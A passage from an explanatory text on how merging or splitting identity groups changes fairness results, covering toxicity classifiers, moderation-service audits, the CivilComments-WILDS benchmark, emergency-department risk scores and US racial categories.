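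In *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification*, Ashktorab, Hoover and colleagues (2023) asked 24 machine learning practitioners to choose which of three toxicity classifiers to deploy. One screen of the evaluation tool showed each classifier's accuracy on comments containing any of the seven terms in the table, treated as a single group. Another showed whether a classifier's decision changed when one identity word in a sentence was swapped for another, which can reveal differences that the grouped accuracy hides. The metrics that practitioners saw influenced which models they considered fair.

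Borkan and colleagues also tested both versions of Perspective on real comments, grouped by the raters' labels. Bias towards toxicity was among the strongest for comments about Black people, gay or lesbian people and Jews, and among the weakest for comments about men, Christians and Asians. The race and religion categories therefore each included one group near the top of the range and one near the bottom.

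The result for Jews is almost the reverse of what Baldini and colleagues found for BERT, where comments about Jews had the smallest gap in the table. The studies used different measures, which may explain part of the difference. Still, an evaluator can't assume that subgroups with similar results on one classifier will be safe to merge when testing another.

Perspective's developers built the newer model to reduce bias. They had found that certain identity words appeared too often in toxic training comments, especially short ones, so they added harmless comments containing those words. On short comments, results improved for most identities but not for Black or Asian, for which the developers had added no comments. As with BERT's correction, the change mostly helped the groups it targeted.

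### Audits of moderation services

More recent studies have tested commercial content moderation services, including older toxicity classifiers and newer systems built on large language models. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five services between March and August 2024. In *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, Achara and Chhabra (2025) tested four services, three of which were also in the first audit. The two audits used very different identity groupings.

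| | Hartmann and colleagues | Achara and Chhabra |
|---|---|---|
| Services | OpenAI, Perspective, Google, Amazon, Microsoft | OpenAI, Perspective, Google, Clarifai |
| Identity groups | Asian, Black, Latinx, Jewish, Muslim, female, LGBTQIA+, disability | Male, White, heterosexual and physical disability, each against all other labels in its category |
| Main comparison | How well each service ranks comments in each group | Share of comments that each service flags |
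| Left out | Combinations of identities; smaller religions | Religion |

Hartmann and colleagues chose their eight groups because they could identify them with few assumptions in most of their four datasets. For each group, they calculated pinned AUC, which is the AUC on a mix of the group's comments and an equal number drawn from the whole dataset. Mixing in other comments dilutes the differences between groups, so the real differences in Civil Comments may be larger than these figures show.

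| Service | Asian | Black | Latinx | Jewish | Muslim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 92% | 86% | 95% | 91% | 89% |
| Perspective | 91% | 87% | 98% | 93% | 89% |
| OpenAI | 80% | 73% | 87% | 77% | 74% |
| Google | 72% | 66% | 73% | 58% | 57% |
| Microsoft | 70% | 58% | 64% | 67% | 63% |

Of the three racial groups, all five services did worst on comments about Black people, and the difference between the best and worst group ranged from 7 to 14 points. Performance on comments about Jews and comments about Muslims differed by no more than 4 points. Once Asian and Latinx people are included, a merged race group therefore hides larger differences than a merged group of Jews and Muslims would. Race looked safe to merge in the *WILDS* and BERT results, which covered only Black and White people. The order is different on ToxiGen, a dataset of mostly machine-written statements, so the pattern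 may be specific to the kind of text in Civil Comments.

The services tended to flag too much harmless content about Black people, but they often missed hate speech against Asian and Latinx people. Merging the three groups into one category could make the pooled rates of both errors look moderate.

An average over a whole dataset can hide even more variation between groups. On ToxiGen, Google's service wrongly flagged 39% of harmless statements overall, but its false positive rate reached 99% for some groups. The test data for the Jewish group had 200 toxic and 200 harmless statements, and the service flagged 385 of the 400.

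Hartmann and colleagues also replaced identity words in sentences with words for a dominant group and measured the change in score. A negative result means the sentence scored more hateful with the original word. They report an average of −0.24 for "gay" and −0.05 for "the broader LGBTQ+ label". It is unclear whether the second figure is for the term "LGBTQ+" or for all the LGBTQIA+ words together. If it is for the term, it repeats what Borkan and colleagues found in 2019; if it is for all the words, merging them hid most of the bias against one of them. Either way, a single LGBTQIA+ result is a poor guide to how these services treat comments about gay people.

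Achara and Chhabra merged far more. Their gender comparison puts women, transgender people and other genders in one group and men in the other. In the Civil Comments training data, comments about women outnumber those about transgender people by more than 20 to one, so the result for this "minority" group is almost entirely a result for women. Their ethnicity comparison puts Black, Asian and Latino people in one group, the merge that the first audit gives the most reason to avoid.

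For OpenAI's service, Achara and Chhabra found a difference in flagging rates of 0.074 for gender, 0.051 for ethnicity, 0.033 for disability and 0.132 for sexual orientation. This measure, demographic parity, ignores whether the comments are actually toxic, so the differences may not all be errors. In Borkan and colleagues' figures, comments about gay or lesbian people were toxic 5.6 percentage points more often than comments about heterosexual people, which could account for about 0.056 of the difference for sexual orientation. That figure may not apply exactly, because Achara and Chhabra used only comments with a single identity label.

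One further test of OpenAI's service used comments that mentioned two kinds of identity instead of one. When comments mentioned both gender and ethnicity, the difference for gender fell from 0.074 to 0.035, while the difference for ethnicity rose from 0.051 to 0.104. When they mentioned both gender and sexual orientation, the difference for orientation rose from 0.132 to 0.171. Results from single-identity comments may therefore understate some disparities that a deployed service would produce.

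The two audits also differ on which services are fair. Achara and Chhabra found the smallest differences between groups in Google's service and the largest in OpenAI's. In Hartmann and colleagues' word-replacement test, OpenAI's service seemed the least biased, while Google's had the lowest AUC on all four of their datasets. The choice of measure probably explains much of this disagreement. Google's service wrongly flagged 58% of the harmless Civil Comments examples in the first audit, and a service that flags most comments about everyone will have similar flagging rates for every group. Achara and Chhabra also did not test any religious groups, so they could not have found the problem with statements about Jews.

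When Achara and Chhabra raised the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7, Perspective became fairer by their measures and Google's service became less fair.

### Perspective's closure and its successors

Perspective is still running as of early December 2026 but is due to shut down after December 31, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw accepted new usage requests only until February and offers no direct help with moving to another tool.

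After that date, nobody will be able to run a new test on Perspective, but some regrouping will still be possible. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) releases Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets. The archive contains record identifiers instead of the texts. Where a dataset has identity labels, an evaluator can match them to the scores and calculate error rates for any grouping, including ones that no earlier study used, which isn't possible with published pooled rates.

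The archived scores are also fixed, whereas the live service's scores could change whenever Jigsaw retrained Perspective, and users could not select a version. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* cites an earlier study that rescored a large set of prompts with the service and found 49% fewer labelled toxic. If an evaluator had compared a result for the religion category from one year with a result for the Muslim label from another, the difference could have come from retraining instead of the grouping.

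The same paper reviews replacements but does not measure their error rates by group. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data from Jigsaw's competitions, so it uses Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. OpenAI now offers its moderation model under a name that always points to the latest version, which could cause the same problem as Perspective's unannounced retraining.

Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are language models that judge text against a written policy. Developers can download and keep a fixed copy of either, but whoever writes the policy decides what counts as harmful. A policy that protects "religion" might produce different errors from one that names Jews, Muslims and Hindus. An evaluator comparing broad and detailed groups on such a model should therefore use the same policy throughout and publish it with the results.

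## What benchmarks do with the same comments

Civil Comments is also a standard test for training methods that try to raise a model's accuracy on its weakest group. Researchers have scored these methods on 4, 16 and 72 groups made from the same comments, so a worst-group accuracy of 70% can mean quite different things in two papers that both use Civil Comments.

### Sixteen overlapping groups

The best-known version is CivilComments-WILDS, one of the ten datasets in *WILDS*. It keeps only the 448,000 comments with identity labels and splits them by news article, so no article has comments in both the training and test sets. The split has 269,038 comments for training, 45,180 for validation and 133,782 for testing.

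The Kaggle competition scored models with a weighted combination of AUC measures. After talking to the dataset's creators, the *WILDS* team replaced this with worst-group accuracy because it was simpler. The team split each of the eight identities into toxic and non-toxic comments, which gives 16 groups. Some of the eight combine several identity labels to make the estimates more accurate. The groups overlap, so a comment that mentions three identities belongs to three groups. A comment that mentions none belongs to no group but still counts towards average accuracy.

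The first results, from 2021, are for DistilBERT, a small language model. Ordinary training, which gives every comment equal weight, reached 92.2% average accuracy but only 56.0% in the worst group. Most comments are harmless, so a model can miss many toxic ones and still have a high average. Showing the model toxic comments as often as harmless ones raised worst-group accuracy to 69.2% and lowered the average to 89.8%.

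That 13-point improvement required no identity labels. The best method used them and reached 70.0%, but its extra 0.8 points are less than the standard deviation across its training runs (2.0 points).

The benchmark score also doesn't show which group is weakest, and the weakest group can change with the training method. After ordinary training, the model caught only 57.4% of toxic comments that mention "other religions". When the team balanced the two labels with a method called group DRO, that figure rose to 72.0%, and the model was least accurate on toxic comments about Christians.

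Low accuracy can come from the labels as well as the model. *WILDS* notes that raters may disagree more about comments on some identities, which would make those labels noisier and harder to predict. Training a model on only one group's comments could show how accurate it can get on them, but the dataset is too small for this, since comments about Black people make up less than 4% of the training data.

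### Four groups: any identity or none

A coarser version sorts comments by whether they mention any identity and whether they are toxic. Each comment then belongs to exactly one of four groups, which suits training methods designed for groups that don't overlap.

Researchers still use this version for training and evaluation. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, November 2025) lists it beside a version with eight identities.

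| | Eight identities | Any identity or none |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 16 | 4 |
| Training examples | 148,304 | 269,038 |
| Test examples | 71,854 | 133,782 |
| Largest training group | 31,282 | 148,186 |
| Smallest training group | 1,003 | 12,731 |

The coarse version allows a more precise estimate of accuracy on its smallest group, which is nearly 13 times as large as the smallest group in *WILDS*. If the test data have the same proportions, that group has about 6,300 test comments, and an accuracy of 70% would have a standard error of 0.6 points, compared with 2.0 points for the smallest *WILDS* group.

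The sizes also show a difference unrelated to coarsening. The eight-identity version has 71,854 test examples, exactly the total across the 16 overlapping test groups in *WILDS*. This version therefore seems to count a comment once for every identity it mentions and to leave out comments that mention none of the eight.

That changes the average accuracy even when the classifier stays the same. The *WILDS* model from the earlier worked examples is right on 90.2% of all test comments, but applying its group accuracies to the 71,854 examples gives an average of 83.9%. Its worst-group accuracy doesn't change, because the 16 groups still contain the same comments.

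Coarse grouping can hide the same model's lowest group accuracy. Pooling the eight identities as in the earlier calculation, again ignoring overlaps, gives about 75% accuracy on toxic comments that mention an identity and 86% on harmless ones. The lowest accuracy among the 16 groups was 69.2%, so the four-group score could be nearly six points higher with no change to the classifier.

The four-group score could instead be lower than the 16-group score, because the coarse version also tests the classifier on toxic comments that mention no identity. A classifier that treats identity words as a sign of toxicity tends to miss abuse that contains none of them. The worst group would then be toxic comments that mention no identity, and the score would not measure unfairness to minorities.

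Papers also define "any identity" differently. Some count any of the eight *WILDS* identities, while others count any of the 24 original labels. The "identity_any" field in the *WILDS* files uses all 24, and *Fisher-Glass Learning* (Mansouri, 2026) does too. A harmless comment about Latino people or mental illness therefore counts as an identity comment under the 24-label definition but falls in the "no identity" group under the eight-identity definition. A paper that uses the field from the *WILDS* files but describes it as covering eight identities misreports the grouping, so readers may need to check the code.

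Mansouri also measured how much a classifier's signal depends on this field. The method removes the part of the signal that a chosen cue could explain, then measures what remains in the weakest groups. The measure was 0.588 with nothing removed and 0.587 after removing the any-identity field. Within a group such as comments about Muslims, the field is always "yes", so it can't separate one comment from another. A score that estimated the field from each comment's words did vary within groups, and removing it lowered the measure to 0.499.

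### Pairs of identities

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) goes in the other direction. It keeps the 16 groups and adds a toxic and a harmless group for each of the 28 possible pairs of identities, such as toxic comments that mention both men and Christians:

16 + 2 × 28 = 72 groups

A comment that mentions three identities now belongs to six groups, three for the single identities and three for the pairs. The next table gives worst-group accuracy at both levels for the methods tested, averaged over five training runs. Only group DRO used identity labels during training.

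| Method | Comments that get extra weight in training | 16 groups | 72 groups | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 57.2% | 52.8% | 4.4 |
| LfF | Those that a deliberately biased model gets wrong | 58.9% | 51.7% | 7.2 |
| CVaR DRO | Those that the model currently predicts worst | 60.2% | 56.5% | 3.7 |
| RWY | Toxic ones, to balance the labels | 67.7% | 61.9% | 5.8 |
| BR-DRO (VIB) | Badly predicted ones that simple features can pick out | 68.7% | 62.9% | 5.8 |
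| BR-DRO (l2) | The same, with a simpler way of picking them out | 68.9% | 62.5% | 6.4 |
| JTT | Those that a first model got wrong | 69.4% | 60.5% | 8.9 |
| Group DRO | Those in the groups with the highest loss | 70.0% | 63.0% | 7.0 |

Every score fell, by 6.2 points on average. No score could have risen, because each is the lowest accuracy among the groups, and the 72 groups include the original 16. Only the size of the drop is evidence of how the models handle pairs.

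Sampling error may account for part of the drop. *WILDS* had warned that the data contain too few comments on some combinations of identities to estimate accuracy well, and suggested writing test sentences from templates instead. If a pair had 50 toxic comments and a true accuracy of 70%, for example, the standard error would be 6.5 points, slightly more than the average drop. Averaging over five training runs doesn't remove this error, since every run uses the same test comments. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* reports only the lowest accuracy, without naming the pair or saying how many comments it has, so a reader can't judge how much of the drop comes from sampling error.

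The finer grouping also changes how the methods rank. JTT falls from second place to fifth, and LfF drops below ordinary training. The standard errors across training runs are between 0.5 and 1.1 points, so some of these changes could be due to chance. Still, someone choosing between JTT and RWY would pick JTT based on the 16-group results and RWY based on the 72-group results.

### Separating the grouping from the model

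The three studies tested some of the same methods, or close variants of them, and the following table compares the methods' worst-group accuracies. The four-group figure is the ceiling calculated above, not a published score. A dash means the studies provide no comparable figure.

| Method | 4 groups, from *WILDS* | 16 groups, *WILDS* | 16 groups, Park and colleagues | 16 groups, *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* | 72 groups, *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* |
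|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 56.0% | 63.7% | 57.2% | 52.8% |
| Balanced labels | – | 69.2% | 73.3% | 67.7% | 61.9% |
| Group DRO | At most about 75% | 69.1% | 70.6% | 70.0% | 63.0% |

Park and colleagues took these three figures from a 2023 comparison by Yang and colleagues. The column in their results is labeled only "CivilComments", but the average accuracies suggest it is the version with eight identities. Ordinary training averages 85.4%, about seven points lower than in the other two studies, which would be expected if the test set left out comments that mention no identity.

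Two comparisons in the table isolate the effect of grouping. The first two figures for group DRO are for one model at two levels of detail, and merging the eight identities could raise its score by almost six points. The last two columns give scores for the same methods on 16 and 72 groups, and adding pairs of identities lowers the scores shown by 4.4 to 7.0 points.

Differences among the three 16-group columns must have other causes. Results for ordinary training range from 56.0% to 63.7% across these columns, a wider spread than the 4.4 points it loses when pairs are added. *WILDS* used DistilBERT, while the other two studies used the larger BERT. If the figures from Yang and colleagues come from the eight-identity version, their models also trained on different data, which excluded comments that mention none of the eight identities and repeated comments that mention several.

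The group DRO entries also differ in their training groups. *WILDS* used only two for the model in this row, toxic and harmless, while *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* used all 16. The two models' scores are within a point of each other.

Methods that ignore group labels during training often use them afterwards to choose settings, and this tuning can matter even more than the model. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* measured the effect on a dataset of bird photographs. JTT's worst-group accuracy was 62.7% when settings were chosen by average accuracy alone, and 84.4% when the choice also used a tenth of the group labels. A method described as needing no group labels may therefore still depend on a particular grouping.

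The type of model can matter more than everything else. In November 2026, Mansouri published accuracies for individual identities from a linear classifier whose only inputs are words and two-word phrases.

| Harmless comments that mention | Linear classifier, Mansouri | DistilBERT, *WILDS* |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | 44.0% | 72.2% |
| Muslims | 60.1% | 80.7% |

The linear classifier wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless comments about Black people. Its accuracies are 21 to 28 points below DistilBERT's. This gap shows how poorly such a simple model handles these comments, but it is not evidence of progress since 2021. Both models raised more false alarms for comments about Black people than for comments about Muslims. An any-identity group would have hidden both this shared pattern and the low accuracies.

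The same classifier could thus score 75% with four groups in one paper and 69% with 16 groups in another. Published scores are comparable only when the papers use the same groups, the same training data, and the same method for choosing settings.

### Training with broad or detailed groups

The groups used for training don't have to match the groups used for scoring. The clearest example is group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), in which the person training the model chooses the groups. At each step, group DRO gives more weight to the groups on which the model currently has the highest loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are.

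*WILDS* first used two training groups, toxic and harmless comments. Among harmless comments, the model did worst on those mentioning Black people. *WILDS* therefore tried four training groups, splitting each label by whether the comment mentions Black people. It used these groups with group DRO and three other methods, including CORAL and IRM, which penalise a model for behaving differently across groups.

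The four methods reached worst-group accuracies between 65.6% and 70.0%, while simply balancing the labels had given 69.2%. These results were the source of the trade-off mentioned earlier, in which accuracy rose slightly for comments about Black people and fell for harmless comments about LGBTQ people. The new training groups did not specifically target comments about LGBTQ people or toxic comments about Christians, which had the lowest accuracy of the 16 groups.

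The team then tried a much finer division, with one training group for each combination of the label and the eight identities:

2⁹ = 512 groups

This model performed much like the other group DRO models, probably because most of the 512 groups are tiny. More than half of the training comments are harmless and mention no identity, so they fall into one group. The other 511 groups average fewer than 240 comments each, and rare combinations may have none.

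Results from *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* also suggest that detailed training groups add little. Group DRO used labels for all 16 groups during training, which cover each identity separately, yet it beat the best method without that information by only 0.6 points. On the 72 groups for comments that mention two identities, its lead shrank to 0.1 points.

The groups used in training can still limit what a method can correct. Park and colleagues calculate the model's average internal representation of each group and discourage the classifier from relying on differences between groups with the same label. With eight identities, there are 28 such differences among toxic comments and 28 among harmless ones. With the coarse groups, each label has only one difference, between comments that mention an identity and comments that don't. A model trained on the coarse groups therefore gets no direct signal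 to treat comments about Muslims and Christians alike.

Their method scored 74.0% in the worst group, compared with 73.3% for balancing the labels. This 0.7-point difference is smaller than the method's standard deviation between runs, which was 1.0 points, so this benchmark can't establish that the added complexity helped.

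## When the labels describe people

The labels in Civil Comments describe texts, but hospitals, lenders and employers have labels that describe people, and errors affect those people directly. If a hospital's risk score misses 30% of the seriously ill patients in one group, a seriously ill member of that group has on average a 30% chance of being missed. A false positive rate for comments about Muslims doesn't give any individual Muslim's risk of being wrongly flagged, because the people who write those comments may not be Muslim.

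Raters choose a comment's labels by reading it, but a person's label usually comes from a form whose options follow a law or an institution's habits. Much of the coarsening therefore happens before the evaluator sees the data. A second team of raters could reread a comment and add detail, but if a form offered only "Asian", the evaluator can't find out who is Korean without going back to the people.

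### Twenty-six groups of emergency patients

*Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) measures what an evaluation loses when hospital records contain only broad categories. It uses data from 418,000 visits by 201,000 adults to the emergency department of one Boston hospital. Patients could describe themselves with a broad category, such as "Asian", or a more specific one, such as "Asian - Chinese". This gave 26 detailed groups within four broad ones.

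| Broad group | Visits | Detailed groups | Visits by patients who gave only the broad category | Smallest detailed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 244,093 | 6 | 92% | Eastern European, 1,297 visits |
| Black | 92,168 | 4 | 83% | Caribbean, 3,625 visits |
| Hispanic or Latino | 35,205 | 11 | 9% | Cuban, 779 visits |
| Asian | 18,321 | 5 | 39% | Korean, 774 visits |

Patients who gave only the broad category count as their own detailed group. In the White group, they account for nearly all the visits. Brazilian patients, whom the hospital codes under White, account for 0.6%, so a risk score could fail for every one of them and barely change the overall result for the White group.

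Movva and colleagues looked at three outcomes: admission to hospital (about 45% of visits), death in hospital or transfer to intensive care within 12 hours (6%), and a return to the emergency department within 72 hours (3%). They trained a logistic regression for each outcome on 64 facts about the visit, including age, vital signs, medical history and a nurse's severity rating. They also tested two scoring rules from earlier clinical research. None of the five scores used detailed race as an input.

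Movva and colleagues compared each detailed group with its broad group on four measures. Three are familiar from toxicity classification: AUC, the false positive rate and the false negative rate, which is one minus the true positive rate. The fourth is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is high when a score identifies most patients who have the outcome and flags few who don't. For the regressions, they repeated the analysis on 1,000 random splits into training and test data and corrected for the number of comparisons.

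The next table shows in how many of the four broad groups at least one detailed group differed significantly from the whole.

| Outcome | AUPRC | AUC | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Death or intensive care | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Return within 72 hours | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

That is 34 of 48 combinations, including all 12 for the false positive rate. Admission predictions, measured by AUPRC, were worse for Mexican, Colombian and South American patients than for Hispanic patients overall, and better for Salvadoran patients. Brazilian patients got worse predictions than White patients overall on all three outcomes.

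Movva and colleagues then compared the variation within broad groups with the variation between them. For variation between groups, which is what most fairness studies of health data report, they calculated the standard deviation of each measure across the four broad groups. For variation within groups, they calculated the standard deviation across the detailed groups in each broad group and averaged the four results. Variation within groups was larger for 9 of the 12 combinations of outcome and measure, and in some cases more than twice as large.

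Small groups have noisier rates, which would inflate the variation within broad groups. To check this, Movva and colleagues randomly subsampled the broad groups until their average size matched that of the detailed groups. For the same combinations, the variation within broad groups was still larger than the variation between them. The check is persuasive but incomplete, because very uneven group sizes can add more noise than equal sizes with the same average. At the overall rate of 3%, the 774 Korean visits would include only about 23 returns within 72 hours.

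The comparison also gives every detailed group in a broad group the same weight, so 250 Cuban patients count as much as 4,169 Puerto Rican patients. Equal weighting suits a question about communities, but the result doesn't show that most patients get predictions very different from their broad group's average.

Group size had no significant correlation with any measure for admission or for death and intensive care, so too little training data for small groups probably doesn't explain the disparities. How often each group had the outcome mattered more. Brazilian patients were admitted less often than other White patients, so the model gave them lower scores, which produced more false negatives and fewer false positives. Admission is a doctor's decision, so the data can't show whether Brazilian patients needed admission less often or had more trouble getting it.

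Outcome frequency can't fully explain the variation, because AUC also varied but did not correlate with it. In three of the four broad groups, the link between the nurse's severity rating and the risk of death or intensive care also differed between detailed groups.

These results all come from one hospital, and Movva and colleagues warn against applying those for particular groups elsewhere. They also suggest that any mapping into broad groups would probably hide important disparities. That is plausible because the differences were so widespread, but they tested only one mapping. Moving Brazilian patients from White to Latino, for example, would change both groups.

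### Training labels and evaluation labels

Broad labels hide a lot, but giving a model the most detailed labels available doesn't always work, as Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022) found when they tested it in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*. Many methods can't use detailed labels at all. Of 26 popular papers proposing fairness algorithms, they found only 16 whose methods could handle more than two groups.

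They used 2018 US Census Bureau survey data from California to predict two things about a person: income, and whether the journey to work takes more than 20 minutes. They trained an ordinary neural network and five fairness methods, and gave each model the race labels at three levels of detail:

- one group for all Asian and Pacific Islander people
- two groups, one for Asian people and one for Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander people
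- more than ten groups, such as Hmong, Cambodian, Japanese and Asian Indian

White and Black people kept their own labels throughout. A detailed group needed at least 300 people, including at least 30 for each of the two possible answers.

Only the training labels changed. Wang and colleagues always measured the gap across the detailed Asian and Pacific Islander groups, even for a model that had seen all of them under one label. They averaged the model's predicted probability over the members of each group g whose correct answer was "yes", called this TPR(g), and took

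gap = largest TPR(g) − smallest TPR(g)

On both tasks, the most detailed training labels did not always give the smallest gap. For travel time, the smallest gap (0.03 ± 0.01) came from the method of Kearns and colleagues, trained with two Asian and Pacific Islander groups instead of more than ten.

Wang and colleagues offer two possible reasons. A model can overfit when a group is small, learning chance patterns in the training data that don't hold for new people. Some groups may also be so similar for a given task that a model does better by treating them as one. The method might contribute too, since it gives less weight to small groups, and dividing a large group produces many of them.

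The 0.03 should not be read as a model that is fair in every respect. Wang and colleagues chose each method's settings by balancing accuracy against the gap:

score = √( accuracy × (1 − gap) )

Here accuracy is the average probability the model gave to the correct answer. Under this formula, a model with an accuracy of 0.66 and a gap of 0.03 scores 0.800, while one with an accuracy of 0.70 and a gap of 0.10 scores 0.794. Someone who cared more about accuracy might choose different settings, and possibly different labels.

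A second experiment shows why the best training groups depend on the task. Wang and colleagues trained each model on the same number of people from a single combination of race and sex, then tested it on Black women. The table gives the AUC, multiplied by 100.

| Task | Trained on Black women | White women | Black men | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 75 | 77 | 75 | 76 |
| Public health insurance | 74 | 71 | 73 | 72 |
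| Travel time | 67 | 63 | 64 | 59 |

For income, data about any of the four groups worked about equally well, so merging the groups for training would do Black women little harm. For travel time, a model trained on White men did 8 points worse than one trained on Black women. Mixing data from Black men and White women nearly closed the gap for insurance but not for travel time, although these results were noisy.

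Wang and colleagues also studied people whose race was recorded as "Other". This group had a fairly definite membership, unlike the leftover groups in text data, which are often a mixture with no clear meaning. In the 2000 census, 97% of the people who chose "Other" also said they were Hispanic. Wang and colleagues compared three ways of handling the group in training: keeping it separate, moving each person to the racial group of the most similar person in the data, and leaving the group out.

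Keeping the group separate often gave its members the most accurate employment predictions, as one would expect from the census history. No approach was consistently best for predicting income, and moving people to other groups improved the results of two of the fairness methods. Wang and colleagues urge extreme caution with such moves, regardless of accuracy. An algorithm that assigned a non-binary person to "male" or "female" would override that person's own answer.

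They advise choosing groupings separately for training and evaluation. For training, a developer should use knowledge of the setting to propose some groupings, then test which works best. Methods that adjust a finished model with only one or two numbers per group can usually use more detailed labels because they are less likely to overfit. For evaluation, they recommend reporting results at the finest level possible, with error bars for small groups and the result for the broader group that contains each one.

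The advice fits the *WILDS* experiments, where 512 training groups brought no clear benefit over two. It also means that a developer who trains on broad groups still needs the detailed labels to check how that training affected each subgroup.

### What a race label measures

Making a label more detailed doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020) argue in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* that fairness researchers treat race as a fixed property of a person, although it is a social category whose boundaries people have changed over time. They adapt the sociologist Wendy Roth's list of what a "race" label can record.

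| What the label records | Usual measurement | Examples of what it suits |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own sense of identity | Open question | Voting, social networks |
| The box the person ticks | Form with fixed options | Population change, disease rates |
| The race that others see | An observer's judgement | Discrimination, criminal justice |
| The race the person thinks others see | Question about other people's views | Perceived discrimination |
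| Physical appearance | Skin colour, hair or facial features | Discrimination, health care provision |

One person can have different labels in different rows. Suppose a man ticks "Hispanic" on a form but police officers usually record him as White. A study of how officers treat people would need the officers' label, while a study of disease rates would normally use his own. Hanna and colleagues warn that if the label doesn't match the process under study, the results may misrepresent or understate disparities.

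Hanna and colleagues' main example is COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending whose treatment of Black defendants started one of the best-known debates in the field. The journalists who exposed the disparity used race labels from a Florida sheriff's office, and one of the journalists told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how the county had assigned the labels. Race labels in police records can come from self-identification, state records or an officer's observation. Finer categories would not have shown which of these sources the county used.

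Labels can even change with the outcome an evaluator wants to study. Hanna and colleagues cite research finding that people who lost a job or went to prison became more likely to report a darker racial category, while those whose position improved became more likely to report a lighter one. In data on reoffending, some people's racial labels could therefore partly reflect their past contact with the police.

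Hanna and colleagues also criticise fairness standards such as equalized odds for treating groups as interchangeable. Equal error rates don't account for the history that put one group at a disadvantage, and a system with equal rates can still rely on records from unlawful policing. This is a fair objection to defining justice as equal error rates, but a weaker objection to measuring those rates, which Hanna and colleagues also consider important.

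In practice, detecting discrimination requires categories, even imperfect ones, because an evaluator with no group labels can't calculate a group's error rate. Hanna and colleagues agree that race "cannot and should not be done away with entirely", because it affects how people are treated whether or not anyone records it. They reject a proposal to replace racial categories with clusters that an algorithm finds in the data, partly because readers would interpret the clusters as races anyway. They ask researchers to explain their categories and, if possible, to collect more than one measure of race.

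The US government is now debating whether to collect such data. Olson and Savage reported in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026) that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission voted 2–1 to propose ending the yearly reports on workforce demographics that tens of thousands of private employers must file. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the reports could encourage companies to justify discriminatory practices to diversify their staff. Her argument concerns how employers use the data, but ending the reports would also remove a source of evidence about discrimination against any group, including the White men whom Lucas has urged to file complaints.

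### The official US categories

Many American datasets take their racial categories from Statistical Policy Directive 15, a standard that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) maintains. OMB introduced it in 1977, largely because federal agencies needed consistent data to enforce new civil rights laws. In its *Revisions to the Standards for the Classification of Federal Data* (1997), OMB split "Asian or Pacific Islander" into two categories, the same division that Wang and colleagues tested.

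OMB (2024) revised the standard again, with three changes that matter for grouping.

- **One question.** A single question replaces separate ones on race and Hispanic ethnicity, and people can choose several answers.
- **A new category.** "Middle Eastern or North African" becomes a minimum category, separate from White.
- **More detail.** Agencies must collect more detail than the minimum categories by default. An agency can ask for an exemption if the benefit would not justify the burden or the risk to privacy.

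The seven minimum categories are now White, Black, Asian, Hispanic or Latino, American Indian or Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, and Middle Eastern or North African, which is new.

The single question on race and ethnicity could change who belongs to the "Other" group. Supporters told OMB that it would reduce the number of Hispanic people who leave the race question blank or end up under "Some Other Race", which the law requires the census to offer. Critics feared that Black Latinos would choose only "Hispanic or Latino" and be missing from the data on Black people. Either effect would change a model's measured error rates for these groups even if the model stayed the same.

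People who choose several answers raise the same problem as comments that mention several identities. The evaluator can count them in every group they chose or put them in a separate group. OMB's notice also withdrew a bulletin from 2000 on how to combine race data for civil rights monitoring, so evaluators who relied on it need to state their own rule.

The Middle Eastern or North African category would separate out a group that the Census Bureau now counts as White, including people who give their origin as Lebanese, Iranian or Egyptian. In *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?*, a Pew Research Center analysis of 2024 data, Meguerditchian (2026) estimates that the group includes 3.1 million people based on ancestry alone and 5.2 million when birthplace, language, family ties and race also count.

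The revision took effect in March 2024 for new data collections, but its wider rollout has been delayed. OMB (2025) gave agencies six more months to submit their plans and extended the final deadline for existing collections by six months, to September 28, 2029. OMB (2026) then extended the deadline for plans by another year, to March 28, 2027. SEARAC, an advocacy group for Southeast Asian Americans, objected that communities without detailed data "remain unseen and underserved".

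The changes may never fully take effect. In November 2026, Meguerditchian said it was unknown when or whether they would happen, and noted that the Trump administration had proposed removing all questions about race and ethnicity from the 2030 census. American datasets will probably mix old and new categories for at least several years. An evaluator comparing them can merge the Middle Eastern or North African category back into White for the comparison and report it separately where it exists.

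### Privacy as a reason to merge

A detailed label can help identify someone, especially when combined with an age, a date or a diagnosis. The Boston data include 250 Cuban patients, and a rare illness might affect only one of them. When Movva and colleagues listed the conditions that were more common in each detailed group, they therefore left out diagnosis codes that occurred fewer than 10 times in that group. A label for a public comment usually carries less risk, because anyone can already read the comment and the label doesn't describe its author.

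Leaving out one small group may not protect its members' privacy if the report also gives the pooled result. Suppose a hospital reports that its risk score missed 12 of 60 seriously ill Asian patients. It also publishes counts for every detailed group except Korean, and these add up to 11 of 58. A reader can subtract to learn that the score missed one of the two seriously ill Korean patients. To prevent this, the hospital has to withhold the counts for a second group or include Korean patients only in the counts for a larger group.

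Privacy can justify publishing results only for broad groups, but the hospital can still evaluate the detailed ones. Staff who already have access to the records can calculate the detailed rates, look for serious problems and then release a merged table. Outsiders can't check the detailed results, though, so they have to trust the hospital's account of them.

### Race inferred from names

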